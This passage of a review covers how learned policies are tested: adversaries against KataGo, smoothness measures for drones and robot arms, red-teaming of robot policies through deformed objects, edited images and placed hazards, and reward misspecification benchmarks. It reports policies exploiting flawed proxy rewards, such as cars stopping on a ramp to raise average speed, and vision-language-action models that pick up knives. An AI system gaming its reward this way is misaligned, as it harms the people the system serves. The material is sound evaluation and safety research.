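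Failure to find a strong adversary is also hard to interpret. Against the version of KataGo retrained over nine rounds, one new adversary won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 visits per move but only 4 percent at 4,096, and training it further did not help. A tester with only that result might have concluded that deeper search made KataGo nearly safe. But the adversary from the final round won 42 percent at 65,536 visits.

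Ordinary strong play is far less effective against KataGo than the attack. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in an official game for the first time. 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) reports that he started with a two-stone advantage and needed 4 hours and 50 minutes. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he had lost the first game of the match badly and went on to win the third. Pelrine had used the attack to beat an older version of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone advantage.

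The frequency can also change once people know about the attack. Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that humans can now beat the best Go programs by imitating weak programs built to defeat them. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as saying he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick at the time.

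## Robots that finish the task but shake, hesitate or wander

Wasted motion drains a robot's battery and causes heat and wear, even when the robot finishes its task. Researchers first noticed the problem as shaking in learned controllers, and they have since devised many measures of how well a robot moves. These measures can distinguish between policies that have nearly the same success rate. But different measures often rank policies differently, and a policy that scores well on them may fail at its task more often than other policies.

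### Drones with steady flight and shaking motors

The pilot of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, requests a rate of rotation around each of three axes, and a controller on the drone turns these requests into motor commands. Neuroflight's controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) flew the Neuroflight developers' best network on a real drone. The network followed the pilot's requests with an average error of 5.19 degrees per second, close to the 5.01 of a conventional controller. But its motor commands oscillated rapidly, and the drone drew nearly three times as much current. Such oscillation could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable, and only a handful of the networks trained for Neuroflight were fit to fly.

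Average error misses this because a drone's body responds much more slowly than its motor commands can change. Suppose a command alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 of full power for 100 steps. The drone flies in nearly the same way as it would under a constant command of 0.5, which has the same mean, even though the alternating command changes 99 times by 0.2, for a total of 19.8.

Shaking can have causes other than the complicated physics of flight. Mysore and colleagues built a toy task in which the agent sees its distance from a target and the best action is to move that distance. Agents trained with standard algorithms tended to learn something closer to on-off control, pushing hard one way and then the other.

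To measure the shaking, the team split the record of commands into waves of different frequencies and calculated

Sm = (2 / (n × f_s)) × Σ M_i f_i

where M_i is the size of the wave with frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies, and f_s is the number of commands per second. The highest frequency such a record can contain is f_s/2. The formula therefore expresses each frequency as a fraction of that maximum, weights it by the size of the wave, and takes the average. A constant command scores zero. The command that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 has all its variation at the maximum frequency, so it scores 50 times as high as a slow wave of the same size that completes one cycle in 100 steps. Earlier measures looked for sharp peaks at particular frequencies, but neural networks often spread their shaking over many frequencies without a clear peak. Scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

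The team's remedy, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), subtracts two penalties from the usual training objective J:

J − λ_T × ‖π(s_t) − π(s_t+1)‖ − λ_S × ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

Here π(s) is the action the policy takes in state s, and the two λ values set the strength of each penalty. The first penalty grows with the difference between one action and the next. The second grows with the difference between the action in the current state and the action in a similar state, s̄, which CAPS creates by adding a little random noise to the current one. This discourages the network from reacting strongly to tiny differences, such as errors in a sensor reading.

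| Controller in real flights | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Sm × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Penalty on change over time only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Penalty between similar states only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by 79 percent compared with Neuroflight, which the paper reports as an "almost 80%" saving in power. The tracking error rose by about four degrees per second but stayed below 10, which the team considered acceptable for flight. Ranking the learned controllers by tracking error alone would have favored Neuroflight, even though it shook.

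The Neuroflight row describes one hand-picked network, while the CAPS row averages ten, all fit to fly. CAPS also used a simpler reward, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference. In simulation, with the reward kept the same, the penalties still made the motors run much more steadily, and tracking was similar.

Engineers normally smooth a jittery signal with a filter, and Mysore and colleagues tried this. But a network trained without a filter has learned how the machine responds to its raw commands, and adding a filter changes that response. In the toy task, some filters caused mild overshooting, and one caused a complete loss of control.

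Both CAPS penalties depend only on differences between actions, so they don't penalize a motor held at full power. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV*, Yu and Lee (2023) found that simulated drones trained with the two penalties still occasionally produced excessive thrust as they rushed to correct an error. Yu and Lee added a third penalty on the distance between each action and a normal one, such as the thrust a rotor needs for hovering.

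The imaginary states in CAPS may be ones the robot would never encounter. ASAP, a successor to CAPS introduced in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026), instead treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. It trains the network to predict its next action from the previous state, and penalizes the difference between that prediction and the action the network takes. It also includes an existing penalty based on a_t+1 − 2a_t + a_t−1, which is zero when a command rises steadily and large when it alternates.

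In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ASAP lowered the shaking score from 1.709 to 0.179, compared with 0.281 for CAPS. Average reward fell from 2,902 to 2,691 with ASAP and to 2,362 with CAPS, although rewards varied so much between runs that these differences are uncertain. Smoothing reduced a simulated arm's average error in reaching for a target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimeters. In a cube-lifting task, the average reward barely changed but the spread of rewards doubled. Kwak and Hwang suspect that the penalties kept some policies from exploring enough to learn the task properly.

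### Two robot arms with similar success rates

Many recent policies for robot arms learn by imitation. Training adjusts a network to predict what a human demonstrator did in recorded examples, so there is no reward to exploit, but researchers still mostly rank the results by success rate. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, added measures of motion to a simulated benchmark of eight two-armed tasks. If x_t is the position of the robot's gripper at step t and Δt is the length of a step, two of the measures are:

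- path length = Σ ‖x_t+1 − x_t‖, the total distance the gripper travels
- jerk = the average of ‖x_t+3 − 3x_t+2 + 3x_t+1 − x_t‖ / Δt³, which is how quickly its acceleration changes

Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is zero when a gripper speeds up steadily and high when it trembles. In the Pack Box task, Wang and colleagues compared ACT, a policy trained only on that task, with Pi-0.5, a large pretrained model they fine-tuned. They also measured the human demonstrators, who controlled the same robot through a virtual-reality system.

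| Pack Box | Success rate | Jerk (m/s³) | Path length (m) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-0.5 | 54% | 27.6 | 4.6 | 567 |
| ACT | 48% | 6.8 | 1.7 | 614 |
| Human demonstrators | 100% | 28.2 | 1.3 | 130 |

The two success rates each have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so they give little reason to prefer either policy. Pi-0.5 had four times the jerk of the other policy and traveled 2.7 times as far.

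Only the human row is restricted to successful runs, so the figures don't quite show that Pi-0.5 packs the box clumsily and ACT packs it gracefully. About half of each policy's runs failed, and a policy that keeps trying after a mistake will build up more distance and jerk than one that stops moving. ACT's results in another task, stacking two blocks, suggest that this matters. It succeeded in only 18 percent of runs, and its gripper traveled 0.58 meters in 877 steps on average, compared with 0.42 meters in 84 steps for the humans. Much of ACT's smoothness in that task may come from hardly moving.

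The human row also shows that low jerk is not the same as skill. The demonstrators had about as much jerk as Pi-0.5, and more than ACT in all eight tasks, although they finished far sooner. Wang and colleagues attribute the jerk to remote control, in which people make many small, separate corrections.

Across the eight tasks, the model with the highest success rate ranked first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures (33 percent). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that success is a poor guide to overall quality. But with six models, the most successful one would rank first about 17 percent of the time on a measure unrelated to success, so success does seem somewhat informative about quality. The comparisons also overlap, because the benchmark includes three kinds of path length and two kinds of jerk, and the measures within each group are almost perfectly correlated. A policy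 that moves very little can therefore win several comparisons at once.

### Separating detours, backtracking and stalling

Restricting the comparison to successful runs avoids the problem of failed ones. *PRM-as-a-Judge* does this in one of its tests, using a process reward model, a network that watches a video of the robot and estimates its progress Φ from 0 (nothing done) to 1 (finished). Three measures follow from the sequence of estimates:

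- Directness is Φ_T × (Φ_T − Φ_0) / Σ|Φ_t − Φ_t−1|, where T is the last step. It falls when the robot makes detours, because the denominator adds up every gain and loss of progress along the way.
- Backtracking is the average gap between the best progress so far and the current progress.
- Stalling is the share of steps in which progress hardly changes.

Three invented runs, each ending in success, show how the measures differ:

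| Estimated progress | Directness | Backtracking | Stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The robot might have dropped an object and picked it up again in the second run, and might have frozen halfway in the third. A robot that waved its arm without affecting the task would also count as stalling, because the measures track task progress, not physical distance.

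In the paper's test, one simulated arm had to hand a microphone to the other. Diffusion Policy, which generates motions by gradually removing random noise, had the most direct successes, averaging 0.949 for directness. The pretrained model π0 averaged 0.884, and RDT averaged 0.845. OpenVLA-OFT, also pretrained, backtracked about ten times as much as Diffusion Policy.

These results depend on the accuracy of the progress estimates. In a separate test, the process reward model was given two moments from the same run and classified the later one as progress or a setback. It was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the smallest changes, its accuracy was 89 percent in simulation but only 66 percent on one set of real-robot recordings. Errors would distort the measures, because an estimate that fluctuates by mistake looks the same as one that correctly tracks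 a robot making detours.

### Grading runs against human judgment

Another approach is to ask people which runs look good and then find a formula or model that agrees with them. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had ten experts grade videos of real robot runs from 1 to 10, considering task completion, smoothness, visible collisions and speed. The experts agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 between one expert's grades and those of the others (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

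The team then checked how well simpler labels matched the experts' average grade. Success or failure alone had a correlation of 0.53. A score combining smoothness, time, collisions and completion reached 0.78 with weights the researchers chose by hand, and 0.90 with weights fitted to expert rankings of other runs. So the physical measurements captured most of what the experts cared about, but the researchers had misjudged how much each one mattered.

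Liu and colleagues also trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to predict the experts' grades. Its predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.81 on familiar tasks and robots, and at 0.71 when both were new. They used it to compare five policies on 100 runs each. RDT succeeded in 56 percent of its runs and ACT in 40 percent, yet RDT's average grade was lower, 2.43 against 3.70. These averages include failures, but even if every failed run had received the minimum grade of 1, RDT's successes would have averaged only about 3.6, below the experts' range for acceptable quality, which starts at 4. No expert graded these runs, so the low grade could partly reflect the model's errors.

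Judging successful runs is harder than judging a mixture of successes and failures. Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, asked fifteen people to rate 105 simulated runs, of which 81 were successful. The reliability of a single rater was 0.82 over all runs but 0.58 over the successful ones. The average of all fifteen raters remained reliable, at 0.95, so Genua and colleagues used it to test their own grading method, SPECTRA. It works in three steps:

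1. A scripted robot completes the task 30 times in simulation from varied starting positions. SPECTRA divides each run into stages such as approaching, grasping and releasing.
2. At each point in a stage, SPECTRA compares the positions and angles of the objects and the gripper relative to one another. Wherever the 30 runs differ by less than about 4 millimeters, it treats the relation as a requirement of the task.
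3. For a new run, it averages the deviations that exceed the tolerance seen in the demonstrations. If this average is c, the grade is e^(−c/2), or zero if the objects end up in the wrong place.

For instance, SPECTRA penalizes a tilted peg because the peg must line up with its hole, but it ignores a ball's rotation because the ball can land in a bin at any angle. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the human ratings of successful runs. The last two columns are based on only 9 and 14 runs.

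| Measure | All seven tasks | Inserting a peg | Closing a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Short path | 0.42 | −0.44 | 0.29 |
| Low jerk | 0.33 | −0.55 | 0.54 |
| Later version of PRM-as-a-Judge | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| General vision-language model | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.18 |

In the peg task, people most liked the runs that lined the peg up precisely, which were not the shortest or smoothest. In one successful run that received a lower grade, the robot missed the hole and pushed the peg against the box before getting it in. For closing a drawer, where precision matters less, people preferred smooth motion, and jerk predicted their ratings better than SPECTRA did.

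The choice of measure also changes which policy looks best. ACT had the shortest paths and lowest jerk of the three policies in this test, but SPECTRA gave it the lowest average grade. The general vision-language model, which the team had not trained for the job, could spot failures but was almost useless for ranking successes. Small misalignments are hard to see on video, but SPECTRA reads object positions directly from the simulator. On a real robot, it has to estimate those positions from a camera.

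### When smoothness predicts success

A smooth policy may work well only when nothing unexpected happens. Diffusion Policy had the cleanest successes in the microphone task, but it completed only 44 percent of its runs, compared with 98 percent for π0 and 100 percent for RDT. *PRM-as-a-Judge* suggests that it recovers poorly once it leaves its usual path. Comparing only successful runs may also make its motion look cleaner than it is, because a policy that fails whenever a run gets difficult succeeds only on easy runs, while RDT's average includes runs where it had to recover. In RoboEval's valve-turning task, ACT had a third of Pi-0.5's jerk and half its success rate. Finding the changes to the objects or scene that make a smooth policy fail takes a deliberate search.

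A large test on a real robot shows where smoothness is informative. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, October 2026) evaluated 281 policies in about 1,700 trials of picking up a network cable's connector with a five-fingered hand and inserting it into a socket. The team also computed 67 measures for each policy without moving the robot, by feeding the policy recorded observations and examining the motions it predicted. They then checked whether any measure correlated with success in the real trials. They counted a correlation as reliable only if it survived a correction for testing many measures and kept its sign when they removed any single policy.

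Five measures passed, all for connector insertion by iDP3, a policy that perceives its surroundings as a cloud of 3D points. Among 21 versions of iDP3, those that moved more slowly, took shorter and more direct paths, and had less jerk and less high-frequency motion succeeded more often. The correlations with success ranged from −0.70 to −0.80, so each measure accounted for about half to two-thirds of the variation in success. The five were so closely related that they amounted to a single smoothness score. Abbas and colleagues explain that jittery predictions make the real hand hover and miss the socket.

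No measure predicted how often a policy picked up the connector, probably because grasps fail at the moment of contact, which a recording can't reproduce for a new policy. No measure worked across different families of policies either. Validation loss is the error in predicting demonstrators' actions in recordings held back from training. It is the closest thing these policies have to a proxy objective, but its correlation with insertion was only 0.08. A developer could therefore use smoothness to choose which versions of one policy to try first on a delicate insertion, but not to choose between two different designs.

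### Slow motion and measures chosen in advance

Slowness can be a fault or a sensible precaution. Lower speed was one of the five measures that correlated with successful insertion, although the five are too closely related to show whether slowness itself helped. Among the grading methods, *Eval-Actions* penalizes longer runs, and the stalling measure in *PRM-as-a-Judge* counts every pause, useful or not. SPECTRA rescales time within each stage, so it doesn't penalize a slow, careful insertion, but it will also usually miss a robot that hesitates in the right position.

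These measures also detect only the kinds of fault that someone has already noticed or thought of. Tracking error missed the shaking motors, and the CAPS penalties on shaking then missed excessive thrust. Path length and jerk missed a gripper that dragged the bin along as it released a ball. SPECTRA detected this because it compares the positions of objects.

SPECTRA learns each task's requirements from demonstrations, which leaves less to choose but makes the demonstrations the standard. If all 30 demonstrations happened to place a can with its label facing forward, SPECTRA would give a lower score to a robot that turned the label away. It would do the same to a robot that found a better way to do the task.

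## Searching for conditions that break a trusted robot policy

Engineers usually test a robot policy on objects and scenes much like those it trained on, so a high success rate is weak evidence of how well it will handle a slightly different bottle or a higher table. Red-teaming can search for the differences that make the policy fail. One approach runs the policy on many altered objects in a simulator. Another alters the robot's camera images and predicts how often the policy would fail, without moving the robot.

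### Deforming objects until the policy fails

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, started from objects that trained policies could already handle. The tasks were picking up 22 household objects, opening a drawer, and pushing a USB plug into a socket. Their search needs only the policy's score on each altered object, not access to its network:

1. On a 3D model of the object, a person or a vision-language model chooses a few points that the search may move. Other points stay fixed.
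2. The search creates ten candidate shapes. For each one it shifts a random half of the movable points by small random amounts and bends the surrounding surface smoothly to follow.
3. The unchanged policy attempts the task with each shape in simulation, from many random starting positions (64 for grasping and 128 for insertion).
4. The search keeps the shapes with the lowest scores, copies them to make the next ten candidates, and repeats steps 2 to 4 for ten iterations in total.

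A search takes between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card. The table gives the largest relative drop in score, so a fall from 80 to 20 percent success counts as a 75 percent drop. For the drawer, the score is how far it opens. For the last column, Goel and colleagues also limited how far the points could move on average.

| Task | Points chosen by | Largest drop | Iterations to lose half | Largest drop with limit |
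|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Model | 76% | 7.3 | 58% |
| Grasping | Person | 63% | 9.1 | – |
| Opening a drawer | Model | 62% | 10.0 | – |
| Opening a drawer | Person | 99% | 6.0 | 45% |
| Insertion, plug shape not observed | Model | 67% | 9.0 | – |
| Insertion, plug shape not observed | Person | 74% | 8.0 | 61% |
| Insertion, using depth cameras | Model | 78% | 6.0 | – |
| Insertion, using depth cameras | Person | 72% | 10.0 | 43% |

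The paper also reports 10 iterations for the two limited searches that ran out of time before reaching a 50 percent drop.

These drops are probably somewhat exaggerated, because each comes from the worst of about 100 shapes. If 100 shapes all had a true success rate of 50 percent and were each tried 64 times, the lowest-scoring shape would score about 34 percent by chance, an apparent relative drop of about 30 percent. Random deformation without the selection in step 4 lowered grasping success by 65 percent, compared with 76 percent for the full method, so even a fairly crude search seems to be enough to find shapes that cause failures.

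Tests on real robots provide better evidence because they use new trials on shapes already chosen. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two of the plugs, along with a mustard bottle and a screwdriver for grasping, and ran 40 trials per plug and 20 per grasped object.

| Printed object | Original shape | Deformed shape | Deformed shape after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first deformation | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
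| Plug, second deformation | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | – |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | – |

The simulator had predicted 25 and 45 percent for the two plugs, so it was fairly accurate for this task. For each deformed plug, the team retrained a separate copy of the insertion policy on both that plug and the original plug, entirely in simulation, and then ran it on the robot. They also retrained the depth-camera policy on five shapes at once, which raised its simulated success on them from 31 to 81 percent.

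The paper reports that retraining preserved performance on the original plug, which is true for two of the three retrained policies. The third, trained on the first deformation, fell from 96 to 87.5 percent in simulation, a drop that chance would not easily explain with 128 trials. The only deformed shapes each policy was tested on were those it had trained on. Retraining protected KataGo against a known attack but not against new ones, and repeating the search on the retrained robot policies would show whether they have the same problem.

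### Forecasting failure from edited images

A simulator needs a model of everything that matters, and realistic lighting, backgrounds and people can take months to set up. It is also hard to guess which changes matter. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used more than 3,000 demonstrations to train a robot arm to grasp objects. Under normal conditions, the arm succeeded about 65 percent of the time. A person standing near the table made little difference, but changing the table's height by a few centimeters cut success to about 10 percent.

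Their method, RoboART, tries to forecast such drops from edited photographs. An image editor changes photographs from the start of ordinary runs according to a written instruction, such as adding a person or turning the table blue. A vision-language model chooses the best of four edits, or rejects them all. The robot's own network turns each image into a long list of numbers before choosing an action, and RoboART measures how far the edited image's list is from those of the most similar training images. A large distance suggests that the scene is unlike those the policy was trained on.

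The method still needs a threshold for "large", and it sets one by conformal prediction. This is a way of choosing a cutoff from past examples so that new examples of the same kind exceed it no more often than a chosen rate. Here the chosen rate is the policy's normal failure rate, 35 percent. RoboART calculates the distance for n ordinary images held back from training, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position

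⌈(n + 1) × R⌉

where R is the normal success rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 70 images and R = 0.65, this is position 47. A new ordinary image is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so it has a 24 in 71 chance, or 33.8 percent, of exceeding the 47th distance. Position 46 would have given 35.2 percent, just over the limit.

RoboART then uses the share of edited images above the threshold as its predicted failure rate. If 60 of 100 images with a blue table are above the threshold, the predicted failure rate is 60 percent. The conformal guarantee limits how often the method flags ordinary images, but it doesn't cover this prediction. The link between more flagged images and more failed runs is a hypothesis that needs testing on a robot.

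Majumdar and colleagues tested the forecasts in more than 500 real trials, covering two policies and twelve conditions: three colors of light, three table colors, four distracting objects, a person, and a different table height. The forecast success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for a policy that combined learned movements with a conventional motion planner, and by 19 points for one that used learned movements alone. The rank correlations between forecast and measured success were 0.8 and 0.7.

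The paper describes an error of 19 points as roughly what noise would produce, since each measured rate came from only about 20 trials. That seems too generous, because with 20 trials, chance alone would put a measured rate off by an average of at most about 9 points. The first forecast is therefore about as accurate as this experiment could confirm, but the second contains real errors.

The method also has settings to choose, such as how many similar training images to compare. The team reported results for settings that were among the best they tried on the same twelve conditions. When they replaced the edited images with real photographs, the standard threshold flagged most of the photographs for the second policy, so they raised the assumed normal success rate from 65 to 80 percent by hand. Someone without robot trials to compare against would have struggled to tell whether that correction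 was right.

Even a rough ranking can help decide what data to collect. For the first policy, RoboART predicted the worst results under blue light, on a blue table, and at the changed height. The team recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of these conditions and continued training on a mixture of old and new data. Success rose to between 2 and 7 times its earlier level in these three conditions, and to between 2 and 5 times under the other light and table colors, where the team had collected no new data. They did not try adding the same amount of data from random conditions, so some of the gain may come from more varied data in general.

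RoboART examines only the first moment of a run and can't detect changes invisible to a camera, such as a heavier object. Google DeepMind later replaced the distance measure with a simulated run. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a video generator to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each movement, and let policies act inside the generated video for eight seconds. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials, the system ranked policies well but predicted success rates that were too low. People watching the videos could also see why some runs failed. For example, a robot told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl reached for a familiar banana instead.

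### Placing hazards in the robot's way

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, searched for harm instead of failure. They tested six vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They kept the instruction the same and added one risky object to an ordinary simulated scene. They defined each violation in advance, such as picking up a knife, knocking over a wine bottle, or leaving a book on a lit stove.

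The team first recorded where the robot moved and grasped in ordinary runs. People then placed the object in one of those areas, checking that the task could still be done safely. An algorithm ran the policy, found the point where the gripper came closest to the object (or the nearest point where the gripper closed), and moved the object about a centimeter toward that point. It repeated this up to ten times, stopping if the violation occurred.

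The models committed the intended violation in 64.9 to 95.5 percent of runs, depending on the model. OpenVLA had the lowest rate and was also the weakest at ordinary tasks, which some violations depend on. To leave a book on a lit stove, for example, a robot must first light the stove. In ordinary scenes, π0 committed the violation in only 0.5 percent of runs. On real arms, π0 and the related π0.5 committed violations in more than 80 percent of trials when the team laid a knife on the target object or put cups in the arm's path.

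Zhang and colleagues used the recorded runs to train a monitor that reads π0's internal signals and stops the robot when a risk score crosses a conformal threshold. On tasks like those in its training, the monitor reduced violations from 90.9 to 31.4 percent and lowered success in ordinary scenes by about 4 percentage points. On two new tasks, it reduced violations from 98.3 to 46.7 percent and lowered success in ordinary scenes by 10 points. The threshold varies over the run so that, at each of 100 moments, 95 percent of known safe runs score below it. A safe run has many chances to cross the threshold, so the total false-alarm rate can exceed 5 percent. This would matter more in ordinary use, where real hazards are rare.

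### Are these failures realistic?

The printed plugs and the knife on the bowl show that the failures can happen outside a simulator, but not that anyone is likely to encounter them. In RedVLA, people adjusted the hazard until a test policy committed the violation, and the algorithm then adjusted it again for each model. A 95 percent rate after that much adjustment, like the Go adversary's win rate, is weak evidence of how often failures would happen in ordinary use.

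Deformed objects raise a similar problem, because Goel and colleagues' limit on movement keeps a shape close to the original but can still allow changes no manufacturer would make. The vision-language model's instructions put resemblance to real objects first, but nobody measured how often such objects occur. RoboART's changes are easier to defend because people chose them from conditions a robot might plausibly meet, then recreated them around the real arm. But its edits also have flaws. For example, colored light does not change the shadows as real light would.

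Choromanski and colleagues checked whether simulated accidents were realistic by reproducing some of them with props. In one, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors were still lying on it. Such checks are necessary because the video generator sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere.

The search can also take likelihood into account. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) looked for the most likely collision between a simulated car and its surroundings at a crosswalk. This requires a probability for each disturbance. A factory could estimate such probabilities for the shapes of its own plugs after measuring several hundred of them, but estimating them for everything a household robot might pick up would be much harder.

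### Runs that succeed but waste effort

A search that scores only task failure cannot steer toward cases where the robot succeeds inefficiently. Suppose that a robot inserts one plug shape smoothly every time and another only after three clumsy attempts. The robot scores 100 percent on both, so Goel and colleagues' search would treat them alike. It might generate the second shape by accident, but someone would have to watch the run to notice the problem. RoboART has even less chance of finding it, because it works from a photograph taken before the robot moves, which cannot show wasted motion.

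The failures a search can find depend on how it scores each run. Goel and colleagues' grasping test moves the object 10 centimeters sideways and back after lifting it, so a weak grip that would have passed a simple lifting test counts as a failure. RedVLA scores safety separately from the task. In its hazard scenes, π0.5 completed the task in about 67 percent of runs, and in 64 percent of runs it both completed the task and committed a safety violation. Nearly all its successes were therefore unsafe, and a search for failed tasks would have missed them.

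*Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach to find trips in which Baidu's Apollo driving software arrived safely but took a poor route. It began with six simulated scenes in which the software drove the best path, then added or moved obstacles and other vehicles in places that should not affect that path. The search discarded collisions and unfinished trips, and favored scenes where the car's path, speed, acceleration and heading differed most from the original trip. On average it found 63.9 scenes with a poor route, compared with 35.4 for the best of nine other methods.

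A similar search for robot arms could look for successful runs with long paths or high jerk. It is hard to tell when the extra movement is wasteful, since a deformed plug may need a slower approach or a second attempt. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by changing only things that should not affect the best path, though they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this. Changing the shape of the object that a robot must grasp could change the best path, so a search for wasted motion would need a new standard of good movement for each shape.

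## Flagging bad policies as outliers in traffic and epidemic simulations

RoboART forecast robot failures by comparing camera images with familiar ones. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) instead compared the actions of new policies with those of a trusted one. It introduced a benchmark to test whether such anomaly detection could identify policies that exploit a flawed reward. The detectors did well on some tasks but little better than guessing on others.

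### Cars that never leave the ramp

In one simulation, cars merge onto a highway from a ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and a trained policy sets the acceleration of the others. The true reward reflects what the designers want, which is short commutes with little acceleration, but the proxy objective rewards high average speed.

Policies with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Policies with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

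Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and all 20 drive at 22 meters per second, the average speed is 22. If the ramp car stops and the other 19 drive at 25, the average is 23.75, so stopping scores higher on the proxy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later trained policies in the same traffic simulator, with minimizing total commute time as the true objective. A policy trained only for average speed led to about 25 times the total commute time of a model of ordinary human driving.

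### Sudden changes as networks grow

Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on nine flawed proxies, in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the simulation. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true reward. With four, the drop was abrupt and came with a change in behavior, such as switching from merging to blocking the ramp. They call this a phase transition. An engineer extrapolating from the smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

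In the epidemic simulation, a policy decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep social-distancing rules, which have five levels. The proxy reward covers effects on health and the economy but not political effects. A larger network tightened the rules much earlier than a smaller one, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But its true reward was lower, because strict rules are unpopular when the public sees few signs of illness. This fault is much more debatable than blocking a ramp.

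Finer control over acceleration was another cause, besides larger networks. When Pan and colleagues gave a traffic policy this control, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. Some policies exploited their proxies even though the proxy and true rewards remained positively correlated across their runs, although in the ramp case the correlation was negative.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

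Pan and colleagues' benchmark, Polynomaly, withholds the true reward from the detector because a city may rarely be able to measure it. For each of five tasks, the detector gets one trusted policy and must classify 10 to 23 others as acceptable or problematic. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized neural network with an acceptable but not maximal true reward.

One of the researchers assigned the correct labels by comparing each policy's true reward with those of the others, and left out ambiguous policies. The labels are therefore based on scores, not on a review of what each policy did. The test is also easier than real use, where a detector would encounter ambiguous policies too.

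The detectors work as follows:

1. Run the new policy 5 times in traffic or 32 times in the epidemic.
2. At regular intervals, take the situation it has reached. Calculate the probabilities P with which it would choose each action there, and the probabilities Q with which the trusted policy would.
3. Measure the distance between P and Q.
4. Combine the distances into one anomaly score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

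Pan and colleagues tried two distances. With M = (P + Q)/2, and sums over the possible actions, they are:

- Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)
- Hellinger distance = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

For accelerations, which vary continuously, integrals replace the sums. Both distances are zero when the policies choose actions with the same probabilities.

Suppose that on some day of the epidemic the trusted policy would tighten the rules with probability 0.1, loosen them with probability 0.1 and keep them with probability 0.8, while the new policy would tighten with probability 0.8 and loosen or keep with probability 0.1 each. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is 0.31 and the Hellinger distance is 0.33. If the policies differ this much on 4 days out of 200 and agree on the rest, the mean Hellinger distance is only 0.007. A policy that differs slightly every day, tightening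 with probability 0.2 and keeping with probability 0.7, has a higher mean, 0.010. The range of the daily distances reverses the order, since it is 0.33 for the first policy and zero for the second.

The table gives the AUROC of three detectors. "Wrong weights" means the proxy counts the right things but gives one of them too little weight.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
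|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

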